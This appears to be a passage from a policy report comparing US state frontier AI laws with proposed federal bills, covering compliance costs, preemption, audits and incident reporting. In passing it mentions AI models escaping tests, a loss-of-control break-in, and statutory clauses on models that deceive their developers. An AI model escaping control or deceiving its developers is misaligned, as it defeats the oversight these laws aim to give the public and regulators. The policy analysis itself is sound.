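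The largest estimate comes from a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion over ten years. Most of this, $561 billion, is tax revenue from the extra economic growth due to AI in one forecast. CCIA counts all of that growth as a benefit of preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. If state laws would instead prevent 5% of the growth, the $561 billion would fall to about $28 billion.

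CCIA also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. These figures come from a list last updated on July 10 of that year, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the 131 cannot include any of the three frontier laws. Many state AI laws deal with deepfakes, child exploitation, privacy or the government's own use of AI.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimates that strict AI rules would cost the state $38 billion a year. But the institute assumes that regulation would make businesses 1% less efficient and workers less productive. Its model can show how such losses would spread through Florida's economy, but not whether a particular law would cause them.

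The only estimate of the cost of complying with a frontier law is small. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read RAISE and estimate how many hours one developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Even if the developer had to do all this work separately for each of the three states, the total would be about $1.7 million, or 0.3% of revenue.

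These numbers are rough guesses by chatbots, and their wide range suggests they deserve little weight. The draft Rinehart described also included audits and other duties missing from the final law, so the real figure for New York could be lower. His earlier study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, found that language models' cost estimates for two other sets of rules were much higher than the official ones. He took this as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but the models may instead overestimate them.

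An hours estimate also leaves out the auditor's fee in Illinois and the sales a developer loses if a safety test delays a release. These could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork, and they come from the measures most likely to make models safer.

### Are small developers right to worry?

Small companies have a good case against the patchwork of state laws as a whole, but a weak one against the frontier laws. Jeremy Kudon of American Innovators Network objected to the Illinois audits, which critics call a barrier to new companies. He told Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, that the rest of the law was "defensible" and close to SB 53. But the law requires only companies with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor, and a startup that successful could afford one.

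(Kudon's answer also shows how quickly an industry can get used to a law. In 2025 his group had lobbied against RAISE, and a year later he described California's version as the standard he had expected Illinois to adopt.)

Even the frontier laws create some problems for smaller companies. The National Law Review notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. The compute total that determines who is a frontier developer includes fine-tuning. The laws are not very clear about whether it also includes the original training when a startup fine-tunes a large model that another company trained and released. If it does, a small company could become a frontier developer with a few days of its own computing. JD Supra advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified. California could remove the doubt by saying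 that a company counts only the operations it performed itself.

The case is much stronger for the other state AI laws, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI to hire people, serve customers or set prices. Compliance has fixed costs, which take up the largest share of revenue at the smallest firms. Crenshaw and Richards estimate that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. For a business with $1 million in annual revenue, that is 1.6% of revenue, eight times the share that SB 53's maximum penalty would take from the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. A small firm also has no staff lawyers to work out which of the 50 states' rules apply to it.

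The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. An expense that large could stop a small company from building the product. A representative of the association told S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", but said the early evidence pointed to a high risk of disruption.

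These are good reasons for states to coordinate their rules on hiring software and privacy, or for Congress to set one standard for them, but not for blocking laws whose main duties fall on a handful of the world's richest companies. When a lobbyist cites the hundreds of state AI bills as an argument against a frontier law, legislators should ask how many of those bills would apply to a developer because it trains frontier models. So far there are three such laws, and a developer can meet most of their requirements with the same documents.

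## Do the lessons reach Congress?

Congress has taken a lot of wording from the state frontier laws but very little evidence about how they have worked. The leading House bill of 2026 combines California's definitions, a reporting deadline that matches New York's, and an audit clause like Illinois's. When introducing it, its sponsors cited a model that had just escaped from a test and the danger of a patchwork of state laws, but no results from any state law.

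### Federal action since 2025

The moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 began as a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules that limited or regulated AI. Supporters had shortened it to five years by then, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that it would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

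President Trump tried to reach a similar result through the courts and federal funding with an executive order in December 2025. The order does not itself cancel any state law. The Justice Department's best-known intervention so far, in xAI's case against Colorado, concerned a law on discrimination rather than frontier models.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but would not let them regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security.

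The administration then began to oversee frontier models itself. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal testing of new models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock describes this as an improvised licensing regime that relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

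Federal officials are now moving ahead of Illinois on audits too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, a year before the Illinois duty begins in January 2028. If developers comply, comparing their behavior before and after January 2028 will not measure the effect of the Illinois audits, because they will already have auditors before that date.

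### What the House bills copied

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced a reworked version of its frontier sections as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The table compares the three enacted state laws with the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. Its entries for the draft are based on descriptions by Trahan's office (*Section-by-Section Summary*) and the Future of Privacy Forum, and its entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

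| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Not reportable as such | Reportable | Reportable |
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
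| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed assessor |
| Public list of developers | New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower rules | California and Illinois | Yes, for reports of federal violations | None |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
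| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
| State frontier laws | | Blocked for three years | Blocked on three subjects, with no end date |

Bullock finds that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came "almost verbatim" from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act moved even closer to the state laws. It cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, added a public list, restored the clause on models that deceive their developers, and again limited catastrophic risk to harm from a "single incident". Future of Privacy Forum had listed all four as differences between the June draft and state law. Someone involved in the drafting had clearly read the state laws closely, though this does not prove that the sponsors used the Forum's comparison.

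The yearly audit is the best example of lawmakers copying a clause before it has produced results. The FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois clause word for word, including phrases that Illinois had taken from New York's discarded draft. It would require developers to hire an auditor within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any version of the clause.

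Some of the changes improve on the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacts a published document must send the Commerce Department the full version, so an official could check whether the redaction was justified. Penalties also add up daily, so a developer that published its framework 100 days late could owe up to $100 million. Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a daily cap may make the federal penalties less strict than the state ones, since several violations could happen in one day. But the federal penalties are far tougher on missing documents, which are the easiest violation to prove.

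The new federal test of a developer's size partly closes a gap in the state laws. A lab that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned only $60 million would face the heavier federal duties but not the heavier state ones. But a company with $700 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would face the heavier state duties and not the federal ones. A lab with no revenue would face neither set of heavier duties.

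The FRONTIER Act's way of updating its thresholds is worse than California's. The Commerce Department must review the thresholds at least every two years, but it may only increase them. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, the department could not lower the thresholds to cover them. California's Department of Technology can at least recommend a change in either direction.

### Do the sponsors cite state results?

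The federal definition of a critical safety incident seems at first to reflect a lesson from California. Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" of a frontier model must be reported even if it causes no harm, so the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified.

But SB 53's failure can't be why the June draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, because the draft came about seven weeks before OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21. Its drafters may have noticed the problem by reading the state laws, or they may have preferred the wider wording that New York had considered and abandoned.

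The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, and one of them used the break-in to argue for it. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A state reporting law was in force and had not required a report, which is evidence about how to write such a law. None of the sponsors quoted there mentioned this, perhaps because hardly anyone had worked it out yet.

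The sponsors' other reasons do not depend on results either. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the need for uniformity among the main arguments in their op-ed for the June draft. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "can be better implemented at the federal level", which is a prediction about federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act has no findings section, where Congress might have set out what the states had learned.

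Bullock, a commentator and not a sponsor, comes closest to drawing a lesson about which rules work. He points out that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. He concludes that a regulator needs the power to set a minimum quality for these documents. The June draft included that power, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements within 180 days. This experience with a law in force supports a specific clause in a federal bill, but there is no evidence that it led to the clause.

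Congress has learned much more about what can pass. The June draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock argues that courts would probably judge a state law by its effect, so a state could not avoid the ban by regulating sales or use in a way that forced developers to change their training. On his reading, the draft would also have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions, parts of Texas's AI law and perhaps some rules protecting children from chatbots. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questioned where development ends and deployment begins.

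The sponsors then narrowed the clause to the catastrophic risks that their own bill covers. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes how this change led the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, to endorse the July bill. The sponsors learned something useful in only seven weeks, but they learned it from lobbying and comment letters.

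### Ceilings, floors and time limits

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling, preventing states from going beyond the federal rule, on three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who checks them, and which incidents they report to governments. Under it, New York's AI office could not ask for a monthly list of minor escapes, and California could not add the independent testing that Newsom has proposed. All the state experiments in frontier AI that this report has followed fall mainly within those subjects.

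The ceiling's three subjects do not clearly cover direct safety rules, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A state might therefore lose its disclosure law and still be free to adopt a much stricter safety rule. Developers would argue that such a rule conflicts with the Commerce Department's power to issue emergency orders, and a court might agree.

The act's timing is also a problem. The clause that blocks state rules would take effect as soon as the act became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For some months, a developer might have no duty to report an incident to anyone except the police in an emergency. A state could argue that its existing law still applies because the clause covers only "new substantive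 obligations". Congress could avoid this dispute by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one begins.

Governments would still learn some things under a ceiling. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations, so officials in all 50 states could see information that now goes to very few of them. The Commerce Department would have to review its rules for frameworks every year. But only the federal government could change the rules, and if it stopped paying attention, no other government could try a different rule to see what it would reveal.

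A floor lets states add to the federal rule. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for a floor, binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They warned against trading "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Like the sponsors of the House bills, they relied on the summer's incidents rather than on a finding about SB 53.

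A federal floor lets states keep trying stricter rules, though still without a comparison group. Governments could learn from this mainly by seeing whether an additional check catches anything. If a California tester found a dangerous capability that a federal assessor had missed, every other government could learn from that case.

Temporary preemption would pause the state experiments. If Congress enacted the June draft on January 1, 2027, SB 53 would stop after exactly one year, New York's law would stop on the day it took effect, and the first Illinois audits would move from 2028 to 2030. The state laws could presumably resume after three years, but their records would have a gap. Bullock worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be larger and harder to deny.

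One advantage of the pause over a permanent ceiling is that Congress would have had up to five rounds of federal audits of developers to examine when deciding whether to extend it. The deadline would not have forced Congress to look at this evidence, but it would have given the states' defenders a date on which to demand that it do so.

### The Senate draft and the midterm elections

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September and still disagreed about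 who should run the safety tests.

Newsom vetoed a duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases in SB 1047, and Hochul removed both from New York's bill, so the senators have no state experience to consult on the two most important parts of their draft. Either rule may still be a good idea. But if California had tried one from 2025, the senators would know how a developer shows that it took reasonable care, and how often it disputes a finding that it didn't.

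By early December, several bills had moved from a ceiling to a floor. The table shows where each proposal stood.

| Proposal | Latest known status | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4 | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to two House committees, July 23 | Blocked on three subjects |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No text by mid-September | Overridden, details unknown |
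| SAFE AI Act | Outline November 19; discussion draft by December 4 | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by December 4 | Stronger laws survive |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Announced by December 4 | Stronger laws survive |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after the referral. The SAFE AI Act began with an outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised bill would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically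 acceptable.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Trahan changed her own bill, possibly because new information persuaded her. But the AI break-ins, a campaign against preemption and an election all came in the months after July, and any of these could explain the change even if nobody had studied the state laws.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result to bring tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte will then be in the minority, and sponsors of a federal minimum standard will find it easier to get hearings. They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the White House asked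 Congress in March to preempt state laws.

### The case for one national rule

The best reason to want a federal law is that the states cannot do the hardest parts of the job. For example, testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon depends on information that state officials generally cannot see. Bullock argues that a federal agency should start building expertise now, because that takes years and AI may soon require serious regulation on national security grounds, which only the federal government could carry out. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.

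Illinois and the federal bills treat auditors differently. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so Bullock expects them to compete by being the least trouble to their clients. Under the federal bills, the government would license assessors and could revoke their licenses. The FRONTIER Act would also make licensed assessors almost immune from lawsuits, which removes one reason to be careful. But an assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix, so it would have a good reason to document problems.

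A federal statute could also restrain the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse within 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. That would improve on how the Commerce Department handled Fable 5 in June.

All of this supports passing a federal law, but very little of it supports displacing state laws. A federal agency could hire experts, license assessors and run classified tests while California continued to collect incident reports. If federal and state rules directly conflicted, the federal rule would already prevail. An agency's expertise also depends on who is in charge, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. State laws would provide some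 protection if a federal agency had the power to act but did not use it.

The argument for a single national market does support a federal ceiling, because under a federal floor the strictest large state could set the rule for the whole country. That matters little for disclosure, where the state laws are similar and cheap to follow. It would matter much more if two states set incompatible rules for training. Congress could block those rules without also blocking state requirements for incident reports and audits.

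A bill may also need preemption to pass. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and Trahan agreed to it in exchange for federal safety rules. That was a reasonable compromise in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but it is a worse one now that three bills offer similar oversight without preemption.

### The case for waiting

Congress could instead wait for the states to produce evidence, which should start to arrive in January. A mistake in a federal statute is also harder to correct than one in a state law. Bullock wants a federal law but fears that a broad ceiling would lock in a framework designed for the AI of 2026, because Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass new rules.

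But Congress would learn less from waiting than one might expect. By January 2029, it could have three anonymous summaries from California, the first report from Illinois and perhaps a few completed audits. These might show which incidents developers report and whether auditors find broken promises, but not how much the laws had reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the administration would keep regulating case by case.

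The state evidence is most likely to help with details, such as what counts as a loss of control or how much access an auditor needs. Congress could set minimum requirements in a statute, leave those details to the Commerce Department, and require the department to compare its own assessments every year with the audits that Illinois receives. Both would cover the same companies, so a problem reported in only one of them would show what the other had missed.
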